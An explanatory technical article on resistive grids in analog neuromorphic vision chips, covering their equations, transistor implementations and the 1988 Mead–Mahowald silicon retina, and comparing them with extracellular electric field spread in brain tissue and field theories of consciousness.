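# Resistive grids in analog vision chips as substitutes for electric field spread in the brain

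## Two ways of spreading a signal without point-to-point wiring

A resistive grid is a lattice of electrical nodes on a chip, with a resistor, or a transistor acting as one, between each node and its neighbours. Raising the voltage at one node also raises it at the surrounding nodes, by less the farther away they are. The signal spreads through whatever conducts, without a wire taking it to a chosen destination. Engineers have put such grids into experimental vision chips since the 1980s, mainly to get the average brightness around each pixel.

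Brain tissue also spreads signals in a way that seems similar. Neurons sit in salty fluid, and current flowing out of one neuron through the fluid slightly shifts the voltage around others, even those it isn't connected to. Neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain uses these shifts. A minority hold that the electromagnetic fields involved are the physical basis of consciousness. If they are right, a processor that copied only the connections between neurons would lack that basis. A chip with built-in lateral spread might then partly substitute for the fields, or it might only appear to.

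### How a neuron produces a voltage outside itself

Electrically, a neuron is a branching tube of conducting fluid inside a membrane that conducts badly. Pores in the membrane, called ion channels, let charged atoms through when they open. When a signal from another cell opens channels far out on a branch, positive sodium ions flow in. That spot now draws positive charge from the fluid outside, and physiologists call it a sink. Charge can't keep building up in the cell, so almost at once an equal current leaves through other parts of the membrane. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, call this outward flow the return current. The current flows in a loop, entering at the open channels, moving along the inside of the branch, leaving through the membrane farther down, and returning through the fluid outside to the sink.

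It is the last leg that shows up as a voltage outside the cell. The fluid conducts well but still has some resistance, and current flows through a resistance only where a voltage difference drives it. So the fluid near the sink sits slightly negative, and the fluid where the current comes out sits slightly positive. For a current *I* that enters a large uniform medium at a single point, the voltage at distance *r* is

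V = I / (4πσr)

where σ is the conductivity of the medium. Take a current of one nanoampere, and 0.3 siemens per metre as a round figure for brain tissue. Fifty micrometres away the voltage comes to about 5 microvolts, and at a hundred micrometres to half that. A real neuron usually manages less at a distance, because its sink and its return current have opposite signs and partly cancel. Seen from far enough off, the pair makes a dipole, and a dipole's voltage falls with the square of the distance.

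Voltage differences between points in the fluid around neurons are typically much smaller than a millivolt, about a hundredth of the voltage across a cell membrane, according to *LFPy* (2014), a paper on software for simulating recordings of these voltages. The fluid fills less than a fifth of the tissue, but its resistance is low enough that neighbouring cells are, for most purposes, electrically decoupled. *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* (2015) reports that a spike, the brief pulse that a neuron sends down its output fibre, measures tens of millivolts inside the cell but only tens to hundreds of microvolts outside it.

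The signal becomes large enough to matter when the contributions of many currents add together. The voltage at any point outside the cells is the sum of the contributions from all nearby currents, and the slowly varying part of that sum, recorded by a fine electrode in the tissue, is called the local field potential. Buzsáki and colleagues call this name "a regrettable malapropism" because the electrode measures a potential, while the electric field is how steeply the potential changes from place to place. Whether the contributions add up or cancel depends on geometry and timing. Pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex, have long parallel branches, so when many of them receive input together their dipoles reinforce one another. The cerebellum is at least as orderly but produces very small fields, which Buzsáki and colleagues attribute to its cells working locally instead of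 in large synchronized groups. A strong local field potential is therefore a sign of coordinated activity, and a busy area of the brain may produce a weak one if its cells are not coordinated.

### Four influences that are easy to confuse

Neurons affect one another by several routes, and the literature does not always keep the names apart.

The best-known route is the synapse, a contact where one neuron releases a chemical onto another. Gap junctions are sometimes called "electrical synapses", but "synapse" alone normally means the chemical kind. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the terminal, and small packets called vesicles fuse with the membrane and release their contents into a narrow cleft. Receptors on the far side open channels in response. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) gives the distance from release site to receptor as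 tens of nanometres and the delay as about a millisecond. The cleft also confines the chemical, so the signal stays between the two cells that share the contact. Synapses are the brain's point-to-point wiring, and they inspired nearly every artificial neural network.

A gap junction is a cluster of channels that join the interiors of two cells, so current passes directly from one to the other without a chemical transmitter. *Two Forms of Electrical Transmission Between Neurons* (Faber and Pereda, 2018) describes most gap junctions as behaving like ordinary resistors. Current runs in either direction and for either sign of signal, although some junctions favour one direction. The current equals the voltage difference between the two cells divided by the junction's resistance, as it does for a resistor between two nodes of a grid. Slow signals get through better than spikes because the receiving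 cell's membrane takes time to charge. The current does not have to travel through the fluid outside the cells, but it can still alter the fluid's voltage indirectly by changing how excitable the cells are or how synchronously they fire.

Volume conduction, the subject of the previous section, is the spread of current and potential through the tissue and fluid around cells. It needs no contact between cells and is not directed at any particular cell. The ordinary EEG shows that it reaches far, since electrodes on the scalp register currents that began in the brain. Volume conduction does not imply that these currents affect the cells they pass. When the extracellular field of a neuron or a population of neurons changes the behaviour of another neuron without a synapse or gap junction, physiologists call the effect ephaptic coupling. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and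 MacIver, 2026) traces the term to Angelique Arvanitaki's work on squid axons in the 1940s.

A neuron's channels respond to the voltage across the membrane, which is the inside voltage minus the outside voltage, so a change outside can affect the cell even if nothing has acted on the inside. When the outside voltage differs from one end of the cell to the other, the difference drives current in through one part of the membrane and out through another. Faber and Pereda point out that these inward and outward currents must balance. A field that pushes one region of a neuron towards firing therefore pushes another region away from it, and the net effect depends on which region has the excitable membrane. Buzsáki and colleagues think it unlikely that a single neuron's spikes affect its neighbours much in this way, but they find an effect more plausible when many cells act in synchrony.

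The remaining route is also chemical but does not require contact between cells. Neurons that use dopamine, for instance, mostly release it into the space between cells, where it diffuses to any receptors within reach. According to estimates collected by Özçete and colleagues, its concentration falls from hundreds of millimolar at the mouth of a vesicle to nanomolar levels within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres. The standard name for this process, volume transmission, is easily confused with volume conduction, and some authors use it for both. *Understanding electrical and chemical transmission in the brain* (2024), for example, includes the spread of electrical currents through the extracellular fluid under volume transmission. The two processes have little in common physically. Diffusion carries particular molecules that only matching receptors can detect, while an electric field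 acts on every charge within it and changes as fast as the currents that produce it.

The distinction between gap junctions and volume conduction matters most for what follows. The resistive grid in early silicon retinas was modeled on a sheet of retinal cells, not on the fluid between cells. *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (Mead, 1990) describes these cells as coupled by resistive connections into a two-dimensional network. The grid's designers did not intend it as a stand-in for cortical fields.

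### Transistors as continuous devices

The chips are analog VLSI (very-large-scale integration) circuits, which pack great numbers of transistors onto one piece of silicon. They represent a signal as a physical quantity, such as a voltage, a current or an amount of charge, which can take any value in a range and vary smoothly in time, as Vittoz (1994) explains in *Analog VLSI Signal Processing*. Digital chips represent signals as binary numbers instead.

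Both kinds of chip use the same transistors. A transistor has a terminal called the gate, and the voltage on the gate controls how much current flows between two others, the source and the drain. A digital designer wants only two conditions from it. Above a certain threshold voltage on the gate the transistor is on, and below the threshold it is off. But "off" is an approximation. A tiny current still flows below threshold, and it depends on the gate voltage in a smooth and very regular way. With the source at zero volts and the drain at a high enough voltage, Vittoz's model reduces to

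I = I₀ · exp[(V_gate − V_threshold) / (n·U_T)]

Here I₀ is a constant that depends on the transistor's dimensions and the manufacturing process, *n* is a correction factor usually below 2, and U_T is the thermal voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature. In one of Vittoz's examples, n·U_T is 40 millivolts, so every extra 92 millivolts on the gate multiplies the current by ten. Engineers call this the subthreshold regime, or weak inversion. In this regime, the current in a small device ranges from about a picoampere to a tenth of a microampere, according to Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues (1989) in *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits*, so power consumption is low.

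The transistor's exponential response to gate voltage comes from heat. Charge carriers face an energy barrier, and at any moment only the most energetic few can cross it. Their thermal energies follow the Boltzmann distribution, so the share of carriers above a given energy drops exponentially as that energy rises. The gate voltage lowers the barrier by a fixed amount per volt, so the number of carriers that cross it grows exponentially.

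Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, noticed that current through a nerve membrane, like current through a transistor, rises exponentially with voltage over part of its range. He traced the resemblance to the same combination of energy barriers and thermal motion. His student Misha Mahowald spelled out the parallel in her doctoral thesis, *VLSI Analogs of Neuronal Visual Processing* (1992). Current through a transistor depends on the voltage across it and, steeply, on the gate voltage. Current through a population of ion channels depends on how far the cell's voltage is from the value at which no current would flow and, again steeply, on the cell's voltage itself or on the concentration of a transmitter.

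Mead's practical concern was energy. He estimated in 1990 that a brain performed an operation with about a billionth of the energy that a digital chip used. Switching a single transistor took only about a millionth of the energy of a digital operation, so the devices themselves could not account for the gap. Mead attributed a factor of roughly 100 to charging long wires, and a further 10,000 to the number of transistors that a typical machine switched for each operation. Digital design reduces a transistor's behaviour to a 1 or a 0, then uses thousands of transistors to multiply. Mead proposed using the devices' physics to do the arithmetic instead. Currents that meet at a node add up, a capacitor integrates over time, and a subthreshold transistor computes an exponential.

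Nothing in this work concerns consciousness or fields. Mead wrote in the same paper that he saw no magic in the nervous system, and that electronics could emulate anything it does once engineers understood the principles. The approach also has drawbacks. Nominally identical transistors differ slightly, and Vittoz shows that the resulting mismatch in currents is worst in the subthreshold regime. Noise also builds up from stage to stage, because analog circuits do not restore each signal to a clean 1 or 0 as digital circuits do. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, a retrospective in memory of Mahowald, Mead (2022) still lists these problems, but he also asks of the digital hardware that now runs neural networks, "why not use continuous physical variables to start with?"

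Continuous signals don't necessarily spread, though. Most analog circuits, like digital ones, keep signals from spreading between neighbouring nodes. Mead explains that computers and nervous systems both need specific connections, which require an insulating barrier around each signal so that charge does not leak to the next node. This barrier is silicon dioxide on a chip and the fatty membrane in a neuron. A resistive grid is a deliberate exception, in which the designer opens a path between neighbouring nodes and makes use of the leakage.

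### What a substitute would have to substitute for

In *Fields or firings?*, Hunt and Jones (2023) accept that spikes and synapses are necessary for consciousness but suggest that the brain's electromagnetic fields, from local to brain-wide, may be its "primary seat". They argue partly from the unity of consciousness, since separate circuits handle colour and shape with few synapses between them, but the field those circuits generate is continuous. They also quote at length an opposing view from Christof Koch, who co-wrote the review cited above on return currents. Koch told Hunt in 2020 that neurons affect each other mainly through spikes and the transmitter they release, and that whether field oscillations influence firing in the living brain is an open question. He compared the fields to heart sounds, which are useful to a doctor but have no function in the heart itself.

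Field theories are among several that give reason to doubt that an ordinary processor could be conscious. Other theories tie consciousness to large-scale rhythms and continuous dynamics, and integrated information theory ties it to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, whatever program it runs. Though these views differ in many ways, they all allow that software could reproduce the brain's input and output, or even its spikes, while running on the wrong physical kind of hardware. An ordinary chip has electromagnetic fields, as anything with moving charges must, but its designers work hard to stop the field of one wire from disturbing the next.

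The resistive grid is probably the clearest case of engineers deliberately building continuous lateral coupling into a chip, and its behaviour is well understood. The designer can change how far a signal spreads by changing the strength of the resistors. Nobody can adjust the coupling so cleanly in a brain. Costas Anastassiou, who led a 2011 study of ephaptic coupling, told Caltech in *Neurobiologists Find that Weak Electrical Fields in the Brain Help Neurons Fire Together* that it is very hard to run an experiment in a living animal with the fields absent to see what changes.

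Whether the grid can substitute for electric field spread depends on three independent questions.

Whether a resistive grid and brain tissue obey the same physics depends on the equations that describe how fast a signal falls off with distance, where current can escape, and whether the spreading voltage acts back on its source. Both pass current through resistive paths, but so do many electrical devices, so that similarity alone is not enough to equate them.

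Two systems can obey the same equation without serving the same function. Steady heat flow through a uniform block of metal obeys the same equation as steady voltage in a uniform conductor, but the block performs no computation. In a vision chip, the spread of voltage has a function because a designer gave it one. For cortex, experiments must first show that the spread of the electric field has a function, and then whether that function resembles averaging over neighbours.

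Whether either likeness matters to consciousness depends on the theory one starts from. A theorist who identifies experience with an electromagnetic field will want to know what field the chip produces, and may not care that the voltages on its nodes follow a familiar curve. A theorist who starts from causal structure will examine how each node affects its neighbours, and will care about the fluid or silicon between them only so far as it changes those effects.

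## How a resistive grid spreads and averages a signal

Comparing a resistive grid with brain tissue requires equations for both. The grid's equations are much simpler and need only Ohm's law and Kirchhoff's current law. Under Kirchhoff's law, the currents flowing into any node add up to zero because charge cannot collect there.

### A single row of nodes

In an endless row of nodes, one per pixel, a resistor R connects each node to the next. Each node also receives its own input, such as the voltage from a light sensor, through a leak conductance G. Conductance is the reciprocal of resistance, so current flows more easily through a larger G. The leak conductance also lets out current that has arrived from elsewhere in the row. If an input is at zero volts, its G is a path to ground.

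Three currents flow into node *n*, one from the input and one from each neighbour:

G·[V_in(n) − V(n)] + [V(n−1) − V(n)]/R + [V(n+1) − V(n)]/R = 0

Now set every input to zero except the one at node 0. At all the other nodes the equation reduces to

V(n+1) + V(n−1) = (2 + RG)·V(n)

R and G appear only as the product RG, which is a pure number. Suppose that the voltage shrinks by the same factor γ at each step away from node 0. Substituting this guess gives γ² − (2 + RG)γ + 1 = 0. The two solutions multiply to 1, so one of them is larger than 1 and describes a voltage that grows for ever with distance. The other is the physical one:

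γ = 1 + RG/2 − √(RG)·√(1 + RG/4)

Square roots inside products are hard to picture. Mahowald, following Mead, therefore compares the result with the smooth curve for a continuous strip of resistive material:

V(x) = V₀·exp(−|x|/L), with L = 1/√(RG)

Here *x* counts node spacings and L is the space constant, the distance over which the voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value. A small R makes it easy for current to travel along the row, and a small G gives it few chances to escape, so either one lengthens L. Because of the square root, a designer who wants to double L has to cut R or G to a quarter. (Readers of the original papers should be careful here, since Maher and colleagues give the name "space constant" to 1/L instead.)

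With RG = 0.04, L is 5 node spacings. The exact factor is γ = 1.02 − 0.2 × 1.005 ≈ 0.8190, against exp(−1/5) ≈ 0.8187 for the smooth curve. The two part company only when the signal dies out within about one node:

| RG | L (node spacings) | γ, exact | exp(−1/L) | Driven node's share of its input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.9049 | 0.9048 | 5% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 0.8190 | 0.8187 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.382 | 0.368 | 45% |
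| 4 | 0.5 | 0.172 | 0.135 | 71% |

The last column comes from balancing the currents at node 0. Current enters through G and leaves through the two lateral resistors, each of which has a voltage of V(0) − γV(0) across it. So G·[V_in − V(0)] = 2(1 − γ)·V(0)/R, which works out to

V(0) = V_in / √(1 + 4/(RG))

For RG = 0.04, a single bright pixel in a dark row raises its own node to V_in/√101, or about 10% of the input. The voltage is this low because the grid averages the bright input with the surrounding inputs, which are all zero.

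### Why the result is an average

The equations are linear, so the voltage produced by many inputs is the sum of the voltages that each would produce alone. Writing *w* for the driven node's share, the voltage at node *n* is

V(n) = Σ w·γ^|n−m| · V_in(m)

with the sum running over every input *m*. The weights add up to exactly 1, because (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equals 1/*w*. If all the inputs are equal, every node therefore settles at that common voltage and no current flows sideways at all. With L = 5, a node's own input gets a weight of 10%, each nearest neighbour 8%, and an input five nodes away a little under 4%. The eleven inputs within five nodes supply about two thirds of the total. There is no edge to the neighbourhood, only a steady loss of influence with distance.

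Averaging suppresses fine detail and noise. If each input carries its own random error, unrelated to the others, a row with L = 5 cuts the typical error to 22% of its original size. For regular stripes, a 2024 homework sheet from UC San Diego's *Neuromorphic Integrated Bioelectronics* (2024) gives the rule that the grid multiplies their contrast by

1 / (1 + L²k²)

where *k* is 2π divided by the distance from one stripe to the next. With L = 5, stripes that repeat every 31 nodes keep half their contrast. Stripes that repeat every 10 nodes keep about 9%.

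All this assumes that the grid does not affect its own inputs, and whether that holds depends on how the designer builds G. In Mahowald's first retina, an amplifier served as G. An amplifier's input draws no current, so the grid could not affect the light sensors. In a later design she fed the grid's voltage back to the sensors, so that raising a node by one millivolt lowered its sensor's output by H millivolts. The voltage across G then changed by 1 + H millivolts, and the leak behaved like a conductance of G(1 + H). The signal still decayed exponentially but over a shorter distance, 1/√(RG(1 + H)). With H = 3, a space constant of 5 would shrink to 2.5. This is back-action, the effect of a shared potential on the elements that produce it, and here it required an extra circuit connection.

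### Two dimensions

On a square grid each node has four neighbours, so Kirchhoff's law has four lateral terms. When the voltage changes only a little from node to node, the sum of the four differences is close to the Laplacian ∇²V, which measures how far a surface at each point departs from the average around that point. The equation becomes

∇²V − V/L² = −V_in/L²

with L = 1/√(RG) as before. On a hexagonal grid, where each node has six neighbours, the extra paths make L about 22% longer for the same R and G.

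In a square grid, the response to an input at a single point is proportional to K₀(r/L) rather than the exponential found in a single row. Here *r* is the distance from the point and K₀ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function with no simpler formula. Horn (1988), in *Parallel Networks for Machine Vision*, obtained this result for a continuous resistive sheet that receives its input through a uniform conducting layer. Close to the point, K₀ climbs steeply, roughly as the logarithm of L/r. Far away it behaves like exp(−r/L)/√r, the form that Vittoz gives for a chip. The √r appears because current leaving a point spreads over an ever wider circle. For L = 5, the voltage five nodes away is 24% of the voltage one node away, compared with 45% in a single row. The driven node also receives a smaller share of its input, about 2% in a numerical solution of the square grid for RG = 0.04,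 compared with 10% in a row.

The function K₀ is infinite at *r* = 0 because the model feeds current into a perfect sheet at a point of no size. This doesn't happen in a real grid, which has no distances shorter than one node spacing. Horn knew of no exact formula for the response of a square or hexagonal grid, but a computer can estimate it easily.

A leaky grid's weighting also comes to a sharp peak, whereas engineers who smooth an image before looking for edges usually want a Gaussian weighting, a bell curve that is flat at the top. Kobayashi, White and Abidi (1991), in *An Active Resistor Network for Gaussian Filtering of Images*, warned that the peak causes trouble when a noisy image goes on to edge enhancement. To fix this, they connected each node to its second-nearest neighbours through negative resistors, which are amplifier circuits that push current the opposite way from an ordinary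 resistor. In their simulations, the response of a square grid fell off faster along the diagonals than along the rows. The response of a hexagonal grid was much closer to circular symmetry, and the grid needed fewer parts.

### How long the grid takes to settle

So far the voltages have been steady. Every node also has some capacitance C, so changing its voltage takes charge. Mead and Mahowald (1988) note in *A Silicon Model of Early Visual Processing* that their transistors have an unavoidable capacitance to the silicon beneath them. When a node's voltage changes, the currents into it add up to C·dV/dt instead of zero.

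If the whole image brightens evenly, all the nodes rise together, nothing flows between them, and each node charges through its own leak with the time constant

τ = C/G

After a time τ, the node has moved 63% of the way to its new value. With round values of 0.1 picofarad for capacitance and 10 nanosiemens for conductance, τ is 10 microseconds. Kobayashi and colleagues' chip, a mesh of 45 by 40 nodes, took 20 microseconds to smooth an image. All the nodes work at once, so this time depends little on the number of nodes.

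The time constant τ does not depend on R, so a designer can change L by adjusting R without changing τ. Fine patterns settle faster than τ, however, because neighbouring nodes exchange charge directly through R. Stripes settle with a time constant of τ/(1 + L²k²), and the grid weakens them by the same factor of 1 + L²k².

A signal that starts at one place reaches other places late. For a row, in the smooth approximation, the equation is

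τ·∂V/∂t = L²·∂²V/∂x² − V + V_in

Physiologists call this the cable equation and use it for the spread of voltage along nerve fibres. In its solution for a very brief pulse at one node, the voltage peaks after about 0.31τ at a distance of L, 0.78τ at 2L and 1.27τ at 3L. The pulse also flattens as it spreads. Its peak at 2L is about a quarter of its peak at L, whereas a steady signal would keep 37% over the same distance, so how far a signal spreads depends partly on how long it lasts. In the equation, every node begins to respond immediately, though at first by amounts too small to measure, so the pulse has no sharp front.

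The equation can be checked against the retinal cells that inspired these circuits. *Linear and Nonlinear Behaviors of the Photoreceptor Coupled Network* reports an experiment on salamander rods, the cells that detect dim light. Gap junctions couple the rods to one another. The researchers injected a current of one nanoampere into one rod for a second and recorded the voltage in six others. They modelled the rods that lay in a straight line as an infinite cable. The measured rise of the voltage agreed with the model once a drug had blocked a type of voltage-sensitive channel in the cells. The drug matters because living membrane has active channels that the equation for a passive grid leaves out.

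The leak G lets a grid stay on indefinitely and still give a local average, because current escapes before it gets far. Without the leak and without a continuing input, the charge already on the nodes diffuses, and the cable equation turns into the equation for heat spreading through a solid. Horn describes how this produces Gaussian smoothing whose width grows with the square root of time. *All-MOS implementation of RC networks for time-controlled Gaussian spatial filtering*, by Fernández-Berni and Carmona-Galán, describes a chip that works this way. The image is loaded as charge on the capacitors and spreads for a time *t* before the connections are switched off. The width of the Gaussian, in node spacings, is √(2t/RC), so a width of 5 takes 12.5 RC and a width of 10 takes four times as long. If the connections were never switched off, every node would end up at the mean of the entire image.

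### Making resistors out of transistors

With the round figures above, an L of 5 requires lateral resistors of 4 megohms. A plain strip of resistive material with that resistance would take up far too much area on a chip. Kobayashi and colleagues used plain strips, but theirs were only 5 kilohms. Mead and Mahowald's manufacturing process had no resistors with high enough values, so they made theirs from transistors.

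Their circuit passes no current when its two ends are at the same voltage. For small differences the current grows in proportion, as in a resistor, and for differences above about 100 millivolts it levels off. A bias voltage sets its resistance from outside. The amplifier that serves as G has the same sort of curve, for which Vittoz gives the formula

I = I_b · tanh[ΔV / (2n·U_T)]

where I_b is the bias current and n·U_T, from the subthreshold equation, is again 40 millivolts. For small differences the amplifier acts as a conductance of I_b divided by 80 millivolts, so the 10 nanosiemens used above needs a bias of 0.8 nanoamperes. "Linear" deserves a loose reading here. At a difference of 40 millivolts the current is already 8% below a straight line, and at 100 millivolts it is about a third below.

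Mead and Mahowald considered this levelling-off of the current an advantage because a failed pixel whose output sticks at an extreme value can push only a limited current into its neighbours, so the damage stays small. Maher and colleagues used it to divide images into regions. Where two regions differ greatly in brightness, the resistors between them saturate and the smoothing stops at the boundary. However, saturation also means that superposition no longer holds. Doubling an input does not double its effect, and the area that a node averages over depends on the image.

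A single transistor can act as the resistor over a much wider range. Boahen and Andreou, in *A Contrast Sensitive Silicon Retina with Reciprocal Synapses*, call a transistor used this way a diffusor. In the subthreshold regime, current crosses the transistor by diffusion, as the random thermal motion of charge carriers produces a net flow from the end where they are crowded to the end where they are sparse. The current is proportional to the difference in concentration between the two ends. Ions pass through the pores of a gap junction in the same way, and Boahen and Andreou chose the device as a model of one. Raising the gate voltage multiplies the concentration at both ends by the same factor, which in effect makes the junction larger. They report that the device works over at least five decades, a range of 100,000 to 1.

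But the concentration depends exponentially on voltage, so a diffusor that is linear in concentration is badly nonlinear in voltage. Vittoz and Arreguit (1993), in *Linear networks based on transistors*, showed that this need not matter. Any network of linear resistors can consist entirely of transistors, provided that the designer considers only the currents. The argument is short. In the subthreshold regime the current between the two ends of a transistor, at voltages V_S and V_D, is

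I = g* · (V*_D − V*_S), where V* = −V₀·exp(−V/U_T)

V₀ is an arbitrary scale, and the pseudo-conductance g* depends on the gate voltage and the transistor's dimensions but not on V_S or V_D. This equation is Ohm's law with a "pseudo-voltage" V* in place of the voltage. The currents are real and still obey Kirchhoff's current law, so everything derived above for a row or a grid also holds with V* in place of V. In particular, superposition is exact. The output is the current leaving through each leak transistor. The transistor's far end must be at a voltage high enough to make V* practically zero there, which makes that end a "pseudo-ground".

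Vittoz puts the linear range at three to six decades of current, which takes up only 180 to 360 millivolts of actual voltage. It holds because the transistor's two ends act independently, each adding its own contribution to the current. Vittoz (2004), in *A Fundamental Property of MOS Transistors (and Its Circuit Implications)*, explains that the independence weakens as designers shorten the transistor. Above threshold, a linear network also needs the same gate voltage on all its transistors. Below threshold each transistor can have its own, and that makes the space constant very easy to tune. For identical transistors,

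L = exp[ΔV_g / (2n·U_T)]

where ΔV_g is how much more strongly the designer drives the lateral gates than the leak gates. With n·U_T at 40 millivolts, a difference of 129 millivolts gives L = 5, and each further 55 millivolts doubles it. Two wires that run to every pixel are enough to change the neighbourhood over the whole chip while it operates.

Boahen and Andreou's circuit only approximates this linearity. It represents the concentrations at the ends of the diffusor by the currents in two other transistors, and the proportion isn't exact because a gate controls its channel only about 75% as effectively as it ideally would. Boahen and Andreou call the error small, but Vittoz, who presents his own retina cell as an improvement, calls it important.

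Two chips that use different devices in their grids may compute the same average with very different patterns of electric potential. In a network of pseudo-conductances, the current falls exponentially with distance from a bright point. The voltage varies with the logarithm of the current, so it changes linearly with distance, by about 5 millivolts per node for L = 5.

### Mismatch

Tuning sets the average values of R and G, but individual transistors vary around them. Vittoz describes this variation by the spread in threshold voltage and the spread in the transistor's overall strength, using 5 millivolts and 2% as examples. In a subthreshold transistor with n·U_T at 40 millivolts, the threshold spread alone causes a 12.5% error in the current, and the two spreads together cause an error of just under 13%.

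Only some of the error in a grid's components reaches its output. Horn describes resistive networks as "remarkably robust" to small errors in individual resistors, and even to errors in the wiring. In a grid with voltage inputs, an evenly lit image drives no current sideways, so the lateral resistors could have almost any value without changing the output. Errors in the inputs also average out. If each amplifier has an offset of 5 millivolts, a row with L = 5 reduces the error to about 1.1 millivolts, and a two-dimensional grid reduces it to about 0.3 millivolts.

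Comparing this clean average with the local input causes trouble because the local offset remains at full size. For a light sensor whose voltage rises 40 millivolts each time the light increases by a factor of 2.7, a 5-millivolt offset looks the same as a 13% change in brightness. Differences within an evenly lit scene are often no larger than that, and Mahowald reports that her first retina produced a mottled image for this reason.

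In grids of pseudo-conductances, the problem arises in the leak transistors. With strong lateral coupling, neighbouring nodes share nearly the same V*, so each leak transistor passes a current proportional to its own g*. If a transistor's g* is 13% too high, its output is also 13% too high. This error occurs even if the grid is exactly linear, because its coefficients are slightly wrong.

Longer and wider transistors match better but leave less room for pixels. The UC San Diego exercise makes the lateral and leak transistors 1 micrometre long and keeps the minimum length, 0.18 micrometres, for those that only read out the result. Running the transistors above threshold also helps. Fernández-Berni and Carmona-Galán did this because they considered leakage and mismatch the main weakness of subthreshold grids when a user needs fine control of the smoothing width. In simulation, their grid stayed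 within 1% of an ideal one even with 10% mismatch. This is partly because charge leaving one capacitor must arrive at another, so an imperfect transistor changes how fast the charge moves but not the total amount. Vittoz suggested choosing tasks that tolerate mismatch, such as recognizing a human face, which he doubted requires 16-bit data.

### In what sense the grid is continuous

*Analog Image Processing with Silicon Retinas*, by Strohbehn, Meitzler and colleagues, describes such chips as processing analog image values in continuous time. The same is true of the leaky grid, which runs without a clock. Its voltages still have finite precision, because thermal noise alone makes the voltage on a 0.1 picofarad capacitor fluctuate by about 0.2 millivolts.

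The grid is discrete in space, and its equations assign voltages only to the nodes. Every point inside a lateral transistor also has a potential, but no other part of the circuit responds to it. The smooth curves exp(−|x|/L) and K₀(r/L) describe an ideal continuous medium, which the grid approximates closely when L is several nodes and poorly when L is less than one. The approximation is least accurate for the finest detail. In a row with L = 5, stripes that alternate from one node to the next keep 1% of their contrast, while the formula for a continuous strip predicts 0.4%. The grid cannot represent anything finer than these stripes.

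## Vision chips built on resistive grids

An eye works both in moonlight and at noon, but within a single scene the light from neighbouring points seldom differs by much. A sensor whose output followed raw brightness would use most of its range on the overall light level and have little left for the objects. A resistive grid helps by supplying the local average, which a circuit can then subtract. Electronic retinas are older than this idea. *Tobi Delbruck silicon retina history demo* (Delbruck, 2023) covers one that Kunihiko Fukushima and colleagues at the Japanese broadcaster NHK published in 1970. Mahowald describes the silicon retina that she and Mead designed as the first VLSI system to compute with a resistive network.

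### The 1988 retina

In each pixel of Mead and Mahowald's chip, a transistor converts light into current, which then flows through two more transistors in series. A subthreshold transistor's current depends exponentially on its gate voltage, so the voltage needed to carry a given current varies with the logarithm of that current. The photoreceptor's output therefore varies with the logarithm of the light intensity over four or five orders of magnitude, from about moonlight upwards.

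Taking logarithms turns a ratio of two light levels into a difference of two voltages. If ink reflects 5% of the light and the paper around it reflects 80%, the ratio is 16 in both a dim room and sunlight, so the voltage difference between ink and paper stays the same.

The receptor's voltage then drives one node of a hexagonal grid through the leak conductance G. Each node has resistive connections to its six neighbours, and its voltage settles at a weighted average of the receptors around it. Finally, an amplifier takes the difference between the receptor and the node. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so

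output ∝ log(I_local / I_mean)

where I_mean is the geometric mean of the nearby light levels, with closer pixels counting for more. If the light doubles over the whole scene, both voltages rise equally, and once the grid has settled the output is back where it was.

The chip had 48 by 48 pixels on a quarter of a square centimetre. It ran in real time on about 100 microwatts, or 43 nanowatts per pixel.

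Every part has a counterpart in the outer layers of a vertebrate retina. The light-sensitive circuit corresponds to a photoreceptor, and the amplifier to a bipolar cell, which carries the signal onwards. The grid corresponds to the horizontal cells, which lie across the signal's path. In many species, gap junctions join these cells into one electrically continuous sheet. The adjustable resistors also have a parallel, since dopamine probably changes how far signals spread among horizontal cells.

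The grid models the connected insides of cells. Mead and Mahowald's account includes the fluid outside the cells only as a source of capacitance. Horizontal cells have fine branches with a lot of membrane, and the capacitance between that membrane and the fluid makes the sheet of cells average over time as well as space. The chip's equivalent is the capacitance between the grid and the silicon beneath it. In the circuit equations, the far side of this capacitance stays at a constant voltage, so no signal passes from pixel to pixel by that route.

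Mahowald argued for the grid because it uses less wire than connecting each pixel separately to every neighbour whose brightness it needs. By her count, separate wires for a neighbourhood six pixels in radius take more than 100 units of wire per pixel, where a unit is the distance between adjacent pixels. A grid takes six units per pixel however far the signal spreads, because all the neighbourhoods share the same connections.

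### How closely the chip matched living cells

Mead and Mahowald set three of the chip's responses beside published recordings, two from bipolar cells of the mudpuppy, a large salamander, and one from a ganglion cell of the cat. (Ganglion cells are the retina's output cells.)

When a flash of light came on, a pixel's output jumped and then sank to a plateau. The jump is the new receptor voltage minus the old average, which the grid's capacitance still holds. As the average rises toward its new value, the difference shrinks. A larger flash raises the average more, so the plateau is lower. The mudpuppy cell's response curves have a similar shape, but they span about two seconds, while the chip's span about 50 milliseconds.

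To measure the response to an edge, they moved a boundary between a darker and a lighter area, with a brightness ratio of about 1.6, across one pixel in small steps. The pixel's output stayed near its resting value far from the edge, but near the edge it dipped on the dark side and peaked on the bright side. A cat ganglion cell's firing rate followed a similar curve. The grid equations predict this dip and peak. Along a row with L = 5, the output at the pixels bordering the edge differs from its resting value by 45% of the step in receptor voltage, and this difference is multiplied by the usual 0.82 for each pixel farther from the edge.

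The remaining comparison concerned the effect of background light. A pixel's output follows an S-shaped curve as the light on it increases, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. When the surroundings were brighter, the steep part moved to higher light levels, which keeps the pixel sensitive in the range where it is working. The mudpuppy cell's curve moved too. However, the chip's curve shows the steady response to a small disc on a fixed background, while the cell's shows the peak response to flashes that filled the whole field.

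These comparisons between families of curves were made by eye. Mahowald's later measurements tested the grid itself more strictly. The output fell off exponentially beside an edge, as expected. She then changed the bias voltages of the resistors and the leaks together, keeping the difference between them fixed, which varied the currents by more than a factor of 1,000. The shape of the response hardly changed, which confirms that the spread depends on the ratio of the two conductances and not on their size. The measured space constant differed by a factor of about two from the value implied by the transistors' dimensions. Mahowald offers several possible reasons, including partly saturated resistors and an inaccurate figure for the pixel spacing.

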